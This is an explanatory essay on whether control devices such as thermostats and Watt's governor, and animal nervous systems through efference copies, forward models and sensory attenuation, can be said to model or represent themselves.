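The same controller does not contain a model of a leak that varies with the time of day. Suppose the leak swings by 1 above and below its average every 24 hours, with time measured in hours. Under the equations, x then swings by about 0.06 either side of zero indefinitely. To remove this error, the engineer would have to add an oscillator with a 24-hour period to the controller and let the error adjust the size and timing of its swing.

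An on/off thermostat fails the condition even for constant disturbances. Ruffini points out that it has no integrator and that the temperature usually keeps cycling between two limits, so it never regulates exactly. Watt's governor also lacks an integrator, which is why a heavier load leaves the engine running more slowly. Neither device is a counterexample to the principle, because the principle applies only to exact regulators.

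The integrator models a constant only in a very weak sense, since a stone that nobody moves also obeys an equation of the form z′ = 0. Unlike the stone, the integrator has a value that errors adjust until it balances the leak, and the internal model principle explains why a perfect controller needs a part like this. This does not imply that the controller can predict tomorrow's leak.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states a general version of the principle that doesn't use linear equations, and lists its assumptions.

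1. The source of the disturbances runs on its own. The plant responds to that source and to the controller, and the controller observes the plant's complete state.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's state changes in a way that no longer depends on what the controller observes.
4. Once it is there, each state of the source goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

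Under all four assumptions, the controller models the source of the disturbances. Baltieri and colleagues note that the third assumption is strong, because a controller that must keep a noisy plant within a margin has to keep reacting to it. An on/off thermostat also violates the third assumption, since it has to keep reading the temperature to know when to switch. The same paper finds the fourth assumption hard to motivate, and a small change to the cold store would break it. If the controller had two integrators side by side, a leak of 1 could leave them at 0.5 and 0.5 or at 0.3 and 0.7, depending on where they started. Regulation would be just as good, but the leak would no longer determine the controller's state.

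The first three assumptions still imply that the controller models the entire system, which consists of the source, the plant and the controller itself. This is the closest result in this area to a theorem about self-representation. But "model" here means a map from the states of one system to the states of another that respects how both change over time, and in this case the map takes each state of the whole system to the controller's part of that state. If the cold store has settled with a leak of 1, an error of 0 and a stored value of 1, the map takes that combined state to the stored value, 1. The stored value could be a poor guide to the leak, but it always matches itself. A state that cannot be wrong about something does not represent it, so the part of the model that covers the controller is not self-representation.

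Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows trivial models. A wall clock would count as a model of the combined system of clock and cold store, even if neither affected the other. They also say that the map belongs to a designer's description of the machine, not to the machine itself.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, proves a theorem that needs none of the last three assumptions and does not require the controller to observe everything. The theorem is meant to cover the simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. It concerns a device and its environment, which change together in steps. At each step, the device acts according to its state, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading,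 and the reading changes the device's state.

An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of device state and environment state that count as success. The device is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a nonempty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once it is there.

The observer can now attribute beliefs to the device. When the device is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in the regulating set. Call this collection of states ψ(x). To deserve the name of beliefs, these collections should change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in B, who does a and then gets the reading s, can work out

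update(B, a, s) = every state that some member of B turns into, under action a, while producing the reading s

If the device's next state is x′, Virgo and colleagues require that

update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′)

which means that every state on the left must also belong to the collection on the right. The new belief may therefore be vaguer than the evidence allows, as if the person had decided to forget some of it.

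A very small room shows how this works. The temperature moves up by one degree at each step if the heater is on and down by one if it is off. The device reads the new temperature, switches off at 21 and switches on at 19. The good set contains every combination in which the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. Starting at 19 with the heater on, the room goes to 20 and the heater stays on, then to 21 and the heater switches off, then to 20 with the heater off, and then back to 19, where the heater switches on. The regulating set has these four members:

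(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20)

It is the only one available here, because a room at 21 with the heater on would go to 22, so "on" means "19 or 20", and a room at 19 with the heater off would go to 18, so "off" means "20 or 21". The table shows the update rule checked for each reading that can occur.

| Device state and belief | New reading | What the evidence allows | Next state and belief |
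|---|---|---|---|
| On, "19 or 20" | 20 | 20 | On, "19 or 20" |
| On, "19 or 20" | 21 | 21 | Off, "20 or 21" |
| Off, "20 or 21" | 20 | 20 | Off, "20 or 21" |
| Off, "20 or 21" | 19 | 19 | On, "19 or 20" |

The rule holds in all four rows only because it allows information to be lost. The reading determines the temperature exactly, but the device has only two states and so keeps less information than the reading provides. If the rule required the two sides to be equal, it would fail in every row.

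Some interpretations fail the test. Suppose an observer took "on" to mean that the room was at exactly 19. With the heater on, the room would go to 20 and the device would stay on, so the device would have to believe that the room was at 19 just after a reading of 20. An observer could consistently take both states to mean "any temperature", but those beliefs would not guarantee that the room was in the good set. The theorem states that a device is a good regulator, for a given good set and regulating set, exactly when the beliefs obtained in this way update consistently, are not all empty and always imply success.

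The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set described in other words. If the system never leaves the regulating set, then any temperature that goes with the present state turns into one that goes with the next state, as the update rule requires. The theorem adds nothing new about the small room for someone who has worked out the four combinations, since they already have all the facts that the beliefs express.

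### When the beliefs are wrong

The attributed beliefs can be false, which makes them more like representations than the rule in Conant and Ashby's theorem. Suppose someone opens a window and the room cools by a degree per step even with the heater on. The temperature drops from 19 to 18 while the device stays on. An observer who still uses the old model of the room has to say that the device believes the temperature is 19 or 20. That model rules out a reading of 18 with the heater on, and the update rule does not limit what the device may believe after an impossible reading.

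It is less clear who decides that the belief is false. Suppose instead that the sensor reads two degrees too high. The device goes through the same four steps while the true temperature moves between 17 and 19. One observer keeps the good set at 19 to 21 and says that the device is wrong because "on" means "19 or 20" and the room is at 17 or 18. Another treats the faulty sensor as part of the environment and chooses a good set of 17 to 19. For that observer, the device regulates perfectly, "on" means "17 or 18", and the belief is true. The second interpretation satisfies the theorem, and the device is the same in both.

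Virgo and colleagues accept this. They describe a model as part of a stance that an observer may take towards a system, in the spirit of Dennett, and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device. The observer has to decide where the device ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system's behaviour. The small-room example supports both points, since "on" cannot mean "19" alone, but nothing in the device settles whether it means "19 or 20" or "17 or 18".

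A designer's intentions or an evolutionary history could determine which good set to choose, as in Dretske's account, and Virgo and colleagues mention both as reasons for the choice. The theorem would then establish that the beliefs are consistent, while the history would set the standard by which they are right or wrong.

The mathematics also does not determine whether the room or the heating device is the regulator. With small changes to the definitions, the room could be the agent and the heating device its environment. A room at 19 degrees would then count as believing that the heater was on, a room at 21 as believing that it was off, and a room at 20 as not knowing which.

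### Regulating oneself and modelling the surroundings

The good set may concern the device's own state instead of the environment's. Virgo and colleagues include this case deliberately because living things mostly regulate themselves. They conclude informally that a system that is a good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment, which they call perhaps surprising.

Take a solar garden lamp whose battery holds at most two units of charge. It gains one unit each day, unless it is already full, and loses one each night. The good set contains every combination in which the battery is not empty, whatever the sky is doing. If the lamp has one unit at dawn, it has two at dusk and one again at the next dawn, so the regulating set can be

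(1, day ahead), (2, night ahead)

The observer then reads a charge of 1 as the belief that day is coming, and a charge of 2 as the belief that night is coming. The lamp regulates only its battery, yet the beliefs are about the sky. If someone shuts the lamp in a cupboard with one unit of charge left, its belief that day is coming will be false.

The theorem gives the lamp no beliefs about its battery, because the belief map always goes from states of the device to states of the environment. The battery's charge is therefore the vehicle of the model and not part of what the model is about. The hypothalamic neurons of a mammal raise the same issue. If the whole animal is the agent, its body temperature is one of its own states, so the theorem gives it beliefs about the weather or its shelter and not about that temperature.

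An observer who wants to attribute to the lamp beliefs about its own charge can redraw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose the lamp has a warning light that comes on when the charge is low. If the warning circuit is the agent, the battery becomes part of its environment, and "light on" can mean "one unit or less". One part of the lamp then represents another, as in the car with a fuel gauge, but the theorem gives this result only after the observer has divided the lamp in two. The theorem does not establish first-person representation, because no step of the proof requires the circuit to treat the battery as its own.

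The theorem also does not cover beliefs about beliefs. An observer could attribute such beliefs to a second circuit by treating the first as its environment, but if the second only copied the first, McCarthy's objection would apply here too.

### Trivial models

The theorem covers every good regulator because it sets no minimum on how much of a model a regulator must have. A doorstop holds a door open by being there. It has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it, that the door is in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and say it need not be taken seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs about the culprit change with the clues and affect where he looks next.

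The small room is near the doorstop's end of the range. Over the four-step cycle, the room is at 20 half the time and at 19 and 21 a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we know whether the device is on, two equally likely temperatures remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The device's state therefore provides half a bit of information about the temperature, while the doorstop's state provides none about the door.

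However, this measure ranks the solar lamp above the thermostat, even though the lamp has no control circuit. With the regulating set above, the lamp always has the right charge for the time of day, so its charge removes all uncertainty about whether day or night is coming. This gives the lamp 1 bit, twice the thermostat's figure. Virgo and colleagues think there is much more to say about how closely a system must be intertwined with its environment for its model to be worth taking seriously, but they do not offer a threshold.

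### Being a model and having one

Some theorists mark the missing threshold by distinguishing between being a model and having one. Conant and Ashby's regulator is a model, in that its behaviour mirrors that of the system it regulates. A system has a model if it contains something that it uses as one. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) apply this distinction to Watt's governor, which they think is best described as being a model of its environment from an external observer's point of view. Brains may have models, and this may matter for imagination, voluntary action, counterfactual thinking, and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

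The most detailed attempt to describe the governor in the language of models comes from active inference. This theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that living things keep their predictions and sensations in agreement, either by revising the predictions or by acting to change what they sense. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can derive the behaviour of a governed engine from it. Let θ be the angle of the governor's arms and θ₀ the angle at which they settle. The observer supposes that a hidden quantity h in the engine produces the angle, and writes

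θ = h + noise

h′ = −α(h − θ₀) + noise

The second equation means that h returns to θ₀, at a rate that depends on α. The agent forms an estimate m of the hidden quantity, and acts to reduce the difference between the angle it senses and the angle it predicts:

a′ = −ps(θ − m)

Here a is the action, p is the precision of the sensing (the inverse of the noise variance), and s is how strongly the action affects the angle. If α is very large, the estimate settles at θ₀ almost at once, so m can be replaced by θ₀. The observer then sets p = μ/I and s = sin θ₀, where μ is the strength of the steam and I the inertia of the flywheel, and obtains

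a′ = −(μ/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀)

Under the engine's equation, Iω′ = μ cos θ − F, when the angle θ of the governor's arms is near its settled value, the speed ω changes roughly in proportion to the difference between the two, in the direction that reduces it. An observer can thus describe the engine and governor as an agent that predicts the angle of its arms and acts to make the prediction come true.

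The derivation is correct, but the choices in it have little to do with the governor. Since p = μ/I, doubling the inertia of the flywheel halves the precision. In the theory's terms, fitting a heavier flywheel to the engine would make the governor less certain of the angle of its own arms. The estimate m drops out of the final equation, and no part of the machine holds it. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the model is a tool that an observer uses, and that looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake. They suspect that virtually any system can be described this way. They also mention that the engine could be treated as the agent and the governor as its environment.

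This result weakens one common argument for self-representation in simple systems. Showing that a system behaves as if it were minimising its prediction errors does not show that it contains a prediction. The result leaves open that some systems do contain one. The cart's Kalman filter, for example, stores its estimate in its own place in memory and computes the next estimate from it.

Seth and colleagues propose, as a practical test, that it is reasonable to hold that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to predictions one would not otherwise have made. The cart and the governor differ on this test. Suppose the cart's position sensor fails just after the filter has estimated 12.5 m, while the controller keeps commanding 2 m at each step. Someone who thinks the filter has a model of the cart will predict that the estimate moves on to 14.5 m and then 16.5 m without any readings, and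 it does. If the governor's belt breaks, its arms fall and open the valve whatever the engine is doing, and describing the governor in terms of active inference gives no reason to expect anything else.

Seth and colleagues think the distinction comes in degrees, and the integrator's behaviour suggests why. If the sensor in the cold store failed and reported zero error, the stored value would stay the same and keep cancelling the leak for as long as the leak didn't change. This is part of what the filter does, but the integrator cannot predict how the leak would change.

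Virgo and colleagues use "has a model" for their theorem because it concerns states that encode beliefs. They concede that in the other terminology it could count as a theorem about being a model, because the observer can choose not to adopt the interpretation. On their usage the doorstop has a model of the door, so the phrase alone is not enough to draw the distinction that Seth and colleagues want.

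### Models as shared information

Ruffini defines a model without an observer's goals or beliefs. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. The readings "19, 20, 21, 20" repeated a thousand times have a low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a thousand readings that follow the weather usually need a much longer one. A regulator R contains a model of the world W if knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter:

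M = K(W) − K(W given R) > 0

He measures the regulator's success by the gap Δ, which is the complexity of the system's output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. His main theorem implies that M is unlikely to fall far short of Δ, because the upper bound on the probability of a shortfall halves with each further bit. If switching on a thermostat makes the readings 30 bits simpler, the probability that the thermostat shares 20 bits or fewer with the world is at most C/1,024. The constant C depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and the theorem does not give its value, so the result is more useful for large gaps than for small ones. Nobody can compute K exactly either, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with ordinary file compression.

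An on/off thermostat contains a model by this definition, although it fails the internal model principle. Its design reflects the facts that heating warms a room, that rooms change temperature slowly and that set points usually stay put. This is a reasonable description of the design, but it concerns what an engineer could learn from the thermostat, which need not itself use any of these facts as information.

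The objection about the rubbish in the streets also applies to simplicity. Suppose the heater jams on and drives the thermometer to the top of its scale, so that it reads 30 all day. These readings are even simpler than the normal cycle, and the jammed thermostat has the larger gap. Ruffini says that Conant and Ashby's use of entropy can reward trivial, predictable outcomes, and his own measure seems to have the same fault. Choosing a different readout can help, but that choice again depends on the observer's idea of success.

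A more serious difficulty is that one thing can share information with another without being about it. Two thermostats of the same make in different cities share nearly all of their information. If the world includes the second, knowing the first shortens the description of the world, so the first counts as containing a model of the second, though neither has ever affected the other. Shared information is also symmetric, apart from small corrections, so if the thermostat models the room, the room models the thermostat to the same extent.

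Ruffini does not apply the measure M to a regulator and itself, but doing so would give the regulator's entire complexity, because a complete description of a thing leaves nothing more to say about it. If self-representation required only shared information, a thermostat would represent itself, and so would a brick, and neither could ever be wrong about itself.

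## Experiments on efference copies in animals and people

An animal that moves can be wrong about itself by mistaking the effects of its own movements for events in the world. When a person looks to one side, the image on each retina shifts, as it would if the room had turned instead. The eye's receptors respond the same way in both cases. Physiologists call stimulation caused by the animal's own action reafference, and stimulation from the world exafference. Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, credits Descartes with perhaps the first explicit statement that the world seems to move when something else moves the eye, but not when a person moves it deliberately.

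An efference copy could explain the difference. Suppose the brain commands the eyes to turn 10° to the left and sends a copy of the command to its visual areas. These areas can then predict that the image will shift 10° to the right. If it shifts 12°, movement in the world accounts for the other 2°. The Kalman filter on the cart used a copied command in the same way.

Writers often conflate the copied motor command with the prediction derived from it. A command to an eye muscle specifies a contraction, while the retina detects moving edges, so something has to convert one into the other before they can be compared. Webb calls this mechanism a forward model and points out that the term "efference copy" tends to hide the problem of conversion. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, use "corollary discharge" for any motor signal that affects sensory processing and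 "efference copy" only for one that subtracts the expected input. Many others use the terms interchangeably.

It takes a careful experiment to show that an animal uses such a signal. In the 1970s, Wiersma and Yamaguchi found nerve fibres in crayfish that responded to moving objects but stopped responding when the animal moved its eyes. The fibres also stopped responding when the experimenters moved the eyes, when there was no command to copy. Sensory feedback from the movement must have silenced them in that case, and it could have done so when the animal moved its own eyes. The best test is to block the movement while the nervous system still issues the command, which physiologists call fictive movement. Any change in sensation must then come from inside the nervous system.

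### Flies with their heads upside down

When the scene around a fly drifts to the right, the fly reflexively turns right, which keeps its view steady. A voluntary left turn also makes the scene drift right, so the reflex should turn the fly back. Flies can still turn freely, so either the motor centres switch the reflex off during a voluntary turn or something offsets the visual stimulus the turn produces.

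In 1950 the German physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested these possibilities by rotating a fly's head 180° about its long axis, which reversed the direction in which the scene moved across its eyes. If the motor centres switched the reflex off, the reversal should have made no difference to voluntary turns. Instead, the fly circled continuously as soon as it began to move in either direction.

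The fly circles because it subtracts the image motion it expects from the motion it sees. Suppose it turns left at 50° a second. Normally the scene moves right at 50° a second, the fly subtracts the expected 50° to the right, and the reflex has nothing to respond to. With the head rotated, the scene moves left at 50° a second. Subtracting 50° to the right leaves 100° to the left, so the reflex turns the fly further left.

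The experiment is good evidence that the reflex stays active during voluntary turns, but weaker evidence for a separate copy. A voluntary turn might instead work by changing the reflex's set point, so that the fly tries to keep the scene streaming right at 50° a second. A normal fly would then turn left at that speed. A fly with its head rotated would detect flow in the wrong direction, turn faster to correct it and so make the error worse. Webb points out that even a simple feedback mechanism can be described as containing a predictor, because its goal can also serve as a prediction of the state that the command should bring about. On that description, a thermostat set to 20 °C predicts 20 °C. But a forward model has to work out its prediction from the command, and nothing in the thermostat does that.

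In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180° and covered the other, and the fish also circled. The circling continued after he removed the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum. It stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that the command signal and the visual signal probably meet there, and introduced the term "corollary discharge".

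### The neuron that quiets a cricket's hearing

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and its ears are on its front legs. Close to the animal, the song exceeds 100 decibels. Without some protection, the song would deafen the cricket to other males singing nearby.

James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from neurons in a cricket's hearing pathway while it sang. The neurons responded to the cricket's own song, but less strongly than they responded to a 100-decibel sound when the cricket was at rest. Poulet and Hedwig then removed one forewing, so that the cricket made the movements of singing without producing sound. The hearing neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing movements. Finally, they cut all the relevant nerves except those from the ears. The cricket's nervous system still produced the motor pattern for singing, though the wings no longer moved, and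 the inhibition continued.

In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found the neuron that inhibits a cricket's hearing neurons while the cricket sings. The neuron's input branches lie in the same cluster of nerve cells as the wing motor neurons, but it plays no part in producing the song. When they made it fire, the hearing neurons responded less. When they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. Few experiments on efference copies trace the effect to a single cell and show that the cell is both sufficient and necessary for it.

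The neuron inhibits the hearing pathway when the wings close. According to Webb, each chirp consists of four bursts of sound, each burst reaches one of the main hearing neurons 15 to 20 milliseconds later, and the inhibition arrives when that neuron's response would peak. But the strength of the inhibition does not vary with the size of the wing movement.

If the neuron's firing represents anything, it represents something about the cricket, but it is hard to say what. If it represents the sound of the cricket's own song, it is wrong in a cricket with one wing. If it represents the movement of the wings, it is right in that cricket but wrong in one whose motor nerves have been cut. If it represents the activity of the motor network that drives it, it is right in all these cases. There was a similar set of candidates for what the arm angle of Watt's governor represents. An intercom that mutes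 its microphone whenever its loudspeaker is on does the same job as the neuron, and a description of its wiring explains it completely.

*Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* gives another reason to think of the neuron as a local switch. Crickets also sense air currents with two organs at the rear of the body, and singing inhibits that pathway too. But this inhibition comes while the wings are opening, before any sound, and making the known neuron fire has no effect on the wind-sensitive cells, so the paper concludes that a separate pathway must exist. Each sense seems to have its own inhibitory signal, rather than sharing a general signal that the cricket is singing.

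Some animals solve the same problem without any such signal. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, describe a marine worm larva that detects water currents with cells at the front tip of its head. Some of these cells sit where the larva's own swimming produces no flow, so they probably respond mainly to currents from elsewhere. According to Webb, when a cockroach flies, its rear sense organs change position, which seems to pinch a nerve and so make some wind-sensing neurons less sensitive. The shape of an animal's body can therefore be enough to filter out the effects of its own movement, without the animal representing that movement.

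### What an electric fish learns to ignore

Mormyrids, a family of African fish, produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They use the pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects, and they also detect the weak electric fields of their prey. The brain uses a copy of the pulse command differently for each of these tasks. In the communication pathway, the copy blocks the response to the fish's own pulse, which leaves the fish sensitive to the pulses of others. In the pathway that senses objects, the fish's own pulse is the useful signal, and the copy strengthens responses that arrive 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command.

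Finding prey is harder because the receptors that detect weak fields respond to the fish's own pulse for about 100 milliseconds, in a complex pattern. A gate that stayed closed that long would also block signals from prey. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt had suggested that the brain might instead add a "negative image" of the expected input, which would cancel that input and let everything else through.

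Curtis Bell found such an image. He paralysed a fish with the drug curare, which also silenced its electric organ. The brain kept issuing the pulse command, which he could record near the tail. He then followed one neuron through several stages.

1. The command alone had no effect on how the neuron fired.
2. Bell delivered an electric pulse of his own after every command, and the neuron responded strongly, with a pause and then a burst.
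3. After several minutes of pairing, that response had shrunk dramatically.
4. Bell stopped the pulses. The command alone now produced a response, and its shape was roughly the original one turned upside down.
5. Over time, this response to the command faded away.

Later work traced the learning to connections that carry the command signal to the neuron at many different delays. A connection weakens if its input arrives just before a certain kind of spike in the neuron and strengthens if it arrives just after. These changes therefore oppose whatever regularly follows the command.

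A simplified calculation reproduces the sequence. Suppose the pulse raises the neuron's firing by 8 spikes a second at some fixed delay after the command, and each command adds a tenth of the remaining response to a stored correction. The response falls to 2.8 spikes a second after 10 commands and to 0.3 after 30. If the pulses then stop, the command alone lowers the firing by 7.7 spikes a second, and this effect shrinks by a tenth with each further command. This is integral control, as in the cold store, except that the fish needs a separate stored value for each delay.

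Like the integrator in the cold store, the correction does not separate causes inside the system from causes outside it. The paralysed fish produced no pulses of its own, but it learned to cancel Bell's because they followed its commands. The fish was deceived if the function of the negative image is to stand for the effects of its own discharge, but the image was accurate if its function is to stand for whatever usually follows the command. On either reading, the image is about an expected input to the fish's receptors, and nothing in it marks the fish as the source.

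Fukutomi and Carlson describe similar learning in mice. When experimenters repeatedly played a sound as a mouse licked, neurons in the first auditory centre of its brain came to respond less to that sound but still responded reliably to other sounds. They caution that sensory feedback from the licking, rather than a copied command, might cause such changes.

### Whether insects have forward models

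The cricket and the fish both predict in some sense, and Webb asked when such a mechanism should be called a forward model. She proposed checking whether it targets sensations that matter to the animal's behaviour, whether its effect matches the expected feedback in both timing and strength, and whether it adapts when the relation between command and feedback changes. The cricket's neuron meets the first condition and half of the second.

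The fish's negative image does much better, since it matches a complex response and adapts within minutes. But Webb observes that a table pairing each command with an expected sensation could replace a model of the body and its surroundings, and here the table would need only one entry because the fish's pulse command is nearly always the same.

In 2004 she judged the evidence for insects suggestive but incomplete. A cockroach starting to escape needs to know where its legs are. It may predict their positions from earlier commands because feedback would come too late, but some insect reflexes take only about a millisecond, so feedback might arrive in time. Flies in a flight simulator seem to ignore visual feedback in the direction they expect and respond to feedback in the opposite direction, but they may also adapt to the apparatus during the test. Crickets that have lost one of their rear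 sense organs can correct the direction of their escapes only if they have been free to move since the injury. According to Jékely and colleagues, later recordings from flies found an efference copy that suppresses the response of visual cells during voluntary turns. This confirms that the kind of signal von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed exists, but suppressing a response does not require a model of the body.

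Subtracting the command would not be enough for many animals. Jékely and colleagues give the example of a fish that stops beating its tail and glides. Its muscles are at rest, but water still flows over the flow sensors along its sides. In zebrafish, the suppression of those sensors can continue through the glide. The nervous system has to allow for the fish's inertia, a property of its body that the command does not include.

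### Where the arm and the eye have gone

The best-known evidence for a forward model in people comes from a 1995 study by Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan. Participants saw their arm briefly and then moved one hand in the dark, sometimes while a motor pushed it forward or back. At the end of each movement they indicated where they thought the hand was. They tended to overestimate how far it had moved, and the error grew with the length of the movement up to about one second, then declined.

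*Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience* (Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues, 2011) summarises a two-stage model that explains the peak in error. Like the cart's filter, the model predicts the arm's next state from the motor command and then corrects the prediction with feedback. Just after seeing the arm, a person has a precise estimate of its state and gives little weight to the sense of limb position, so errors in the forward model accumulate. As the estimate becomes less certain, the person relies more on feedback, which reduces the error. With prediction alone, the error would have kept growing, and feedback alone would not obviously produce a peak.

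Many models can fit a curve that rises and falls, so recordings and interventions in monkeys provide support. Neurons in one area of the parietal cortex each respond to objects in a particular part of the visual field, about 70 milliseconds after an object appears there. When a monkey was about to make an eye movement that would bring an object into that part, the neurons began to fire 80 milliseconds before the eye moved, about 150 milliseconds earlier than visual input alone would allow.

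A later experiment tested whether monkeys rely on such signals. In the double-step task, two targets flash and disappear before the eyes move, and the monkey has to look at where each one was in turn. Suppose the first was 10° to the right, and the second 10° to the right and 10° up. After looking at the first, the monkey needs to look straight up. If it ignored its own first movement, it would move its eyes 10° right and 10° up, and end 10° too far to the right. Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz found that a pathway from the midbrain through the thalamus to the frontal cortex carries the direction and size of the coming eye movement. When they inactivated it, the monkeys did worse on the task.

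The eye-movement signal is about where the eye will go next, another part of the brain uses it, and it can be wrong, for instance if the experimenter holds the eye still. The estimate of arm position has the same features, and the participants in the dark misjudged where their own arms were. Under the definition that requires only aboutness and the possibility of error, people and monkeys represent some of their own states.

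The cart with the Kalman filter also uses its own commands to predict its motion. The arm and the eye are harder to predict than a cart, and the brain can revise its predictions. When experimenters added a load to monkeys' head movements, the neural response to the difference between expected and actual motion changed gradually over successive trials, as it would if the brain were learning the new dynamics. But the wheeled robot that revised its stored wheel radius also learned about its own body. The experiments show that one part of an animal can represent another, but the estimate of the arm or eye does not have to identify the animal as its owner.

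### Self-produced touch

Hardly anyone can tickle themselves. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert studied this with two robots. Participants moved one robot with the left hand, and the other reproduced the movement as a stroke on the right palm. Participants rated these strokes as less tickly and less intense than strokes that a robot made by itself. The experimenters also delayed the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the hand's movement, or rotated its direction. The touch became more tickly as the delay or rotation increased.

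The participants caused every delayed stroke, so the mechanism responds to how well a touch matches the expected one, not to whether the person caused it. Bell's fish made the opposite error by learning to cancel a stimulus that came from somebody else. *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, from January 2025, describes the same dependence on time and space, with the touch losing less of its strength as the delay grows and as the touching and touched body parts move further apart.

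A second method measures the effect in units of force. A lever presses on a participant's left index finger, and the participant tries to reproduce the force by pressing on the lever with the right index finger or by adjusting a device that controls the lever. People typically press too hard when they use the finger directly. If a self-produced press feels two thirds as strong as an external one, a participant must press with 3 newtons to match a target of 2 newtons.

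*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (June 2025) keeps the predictive account but proposes that the brain divides the sensation by a quantity that depends on a noisy prediction. If the sensation varies from trial to trial between 60 and 75 per cent of its full strength, the matching force varies between 3.3 and 2.7 newtons, even for a person who presses with perfect steadiness. That would explain why people's presses vary more than otherwise expected.

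Recent research further challenges the claim that a copied command explains why the brain responds less to stimuli people produce themselves. *Prediction-based sensory attenuation is related to prediction-based motor attenuation* (December 2025) points out that the brain also responds less to a stimulus made predictable by an external warning cue, even though no command produces that stimulus and so there is none to copy. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, from the same month, calls the standard picture "too simplistic" because the effect also depends on whether people can predict when a stimulus will come and what it will be.

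*Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* (October 2025) offers a more radical alternative. When people judge a series of stimuli, their judgments drift towards the average of the series, so strong stimuli seem weaker and weak ones stronger. Suppose the average touch has a strength of 2, and judgments drift further for self-produced touches than for external ones. A self-produced touch of 3 would then seem weaker than an external touch of 3, but a self-produced touch of 1 would seem stronger than an external touch of 1. An experiment that used only strong touches would find attenuation even if the brain cancelled none of the sensation.

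Other work, such as *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, treats the problem as an inference about causes. Suppose that, before feeling a touch, a person thinks it equally likely to come from their own movement or from something else. A touch at the expected moment might have a probability of 0.8 if the person caused it and 0.1 if not, so the probability that they caused it is 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. If the touch comes late and is equally improbable under both hypotheses, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Such an estimate would be about the origin of a sensation and could be mistaken. If brains compute it, it is a better candidate for representing the person as a cause than a gate or a negative image.

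The strongest new evidence for the forward model comes from a July 2026 study, *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*. It used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Before people touched themselves, the cerebellum's influence on the part of the cortex that processes touch increased. The increase was smaller in a control condition with similar movements, in which the touch corresponded less closely to the action. The paper calls this the first neural evidence of such an influence before self-touch. Because the increase came before the touch, sensory feedback from the touch cannot explain it, and the control makes it unlikely that movement alone does. However, the measure is statistical and cannot show what information the cerebellum's signal carries about the coming touch.

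These papers do not overturn the basic observation that people judge many self-produced touches to be weaker. However, the judgment is poor evidence that the brain has labelled the touch as its own, because predictability and the way people make judgments can also produce it.

### Self-specifying without self-representing

Christoff and colleagues accept that loops like these contain no representation of the self, but argue that they still matter to self-experience. They start from William James's distinction between the "Me", the self as an object of thought, and the "I", the self as the subject that perceives and acts. Brain-imaging studies of the self mostly ask people to recognise their own faces or judge their own characters, which concerns the "Me". Christoff and colleagues think the "I" depends on what they call self-specifying processes, which distinguish self from non-self in practice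 without describing the self.

Their example is biting a lemon. The experience has a content, the acid taste, and a perspective, since it is the biter who tastes it. The nervous system gives the taste that perspective by relating the command to bite to the resulting taste. No part of the process needs to represent who is biting.

The circuit that compares commands with feedback receives commands only from its own animal's motor centres. It can be wrong about what a command will do, but it cannot mistake another animal's command for its own, because it never receives one. Since it cannot be wrong about whose commands they are, it does not represent whose they are. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures* distinguishes these processes from thinking about or representing oneself, but holds that they provide the basis for first-person thoughts in which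 one cannot misidentify oneself as the subject.

Christoff and colleagues define "self-specifying" broadly, applying it to any process that specifies the self as subject and agent by implementing a working distinction between self and non-self. The cart's filter separates the movement its command caused from other movement. The second main example Christoff and colleagues give is homeostatic regulation, which uses signals about the body's internal state to keep that state within narrow limits, and a thermostat does something similar for a house. They could answer that homeostasis preserves the organism that does the regulating, while a thermostat can keep working even as the house deteriorates. That answer excludes the thermostat, but it relies on self-maintenance rather than on the comparison of commands with feedback.

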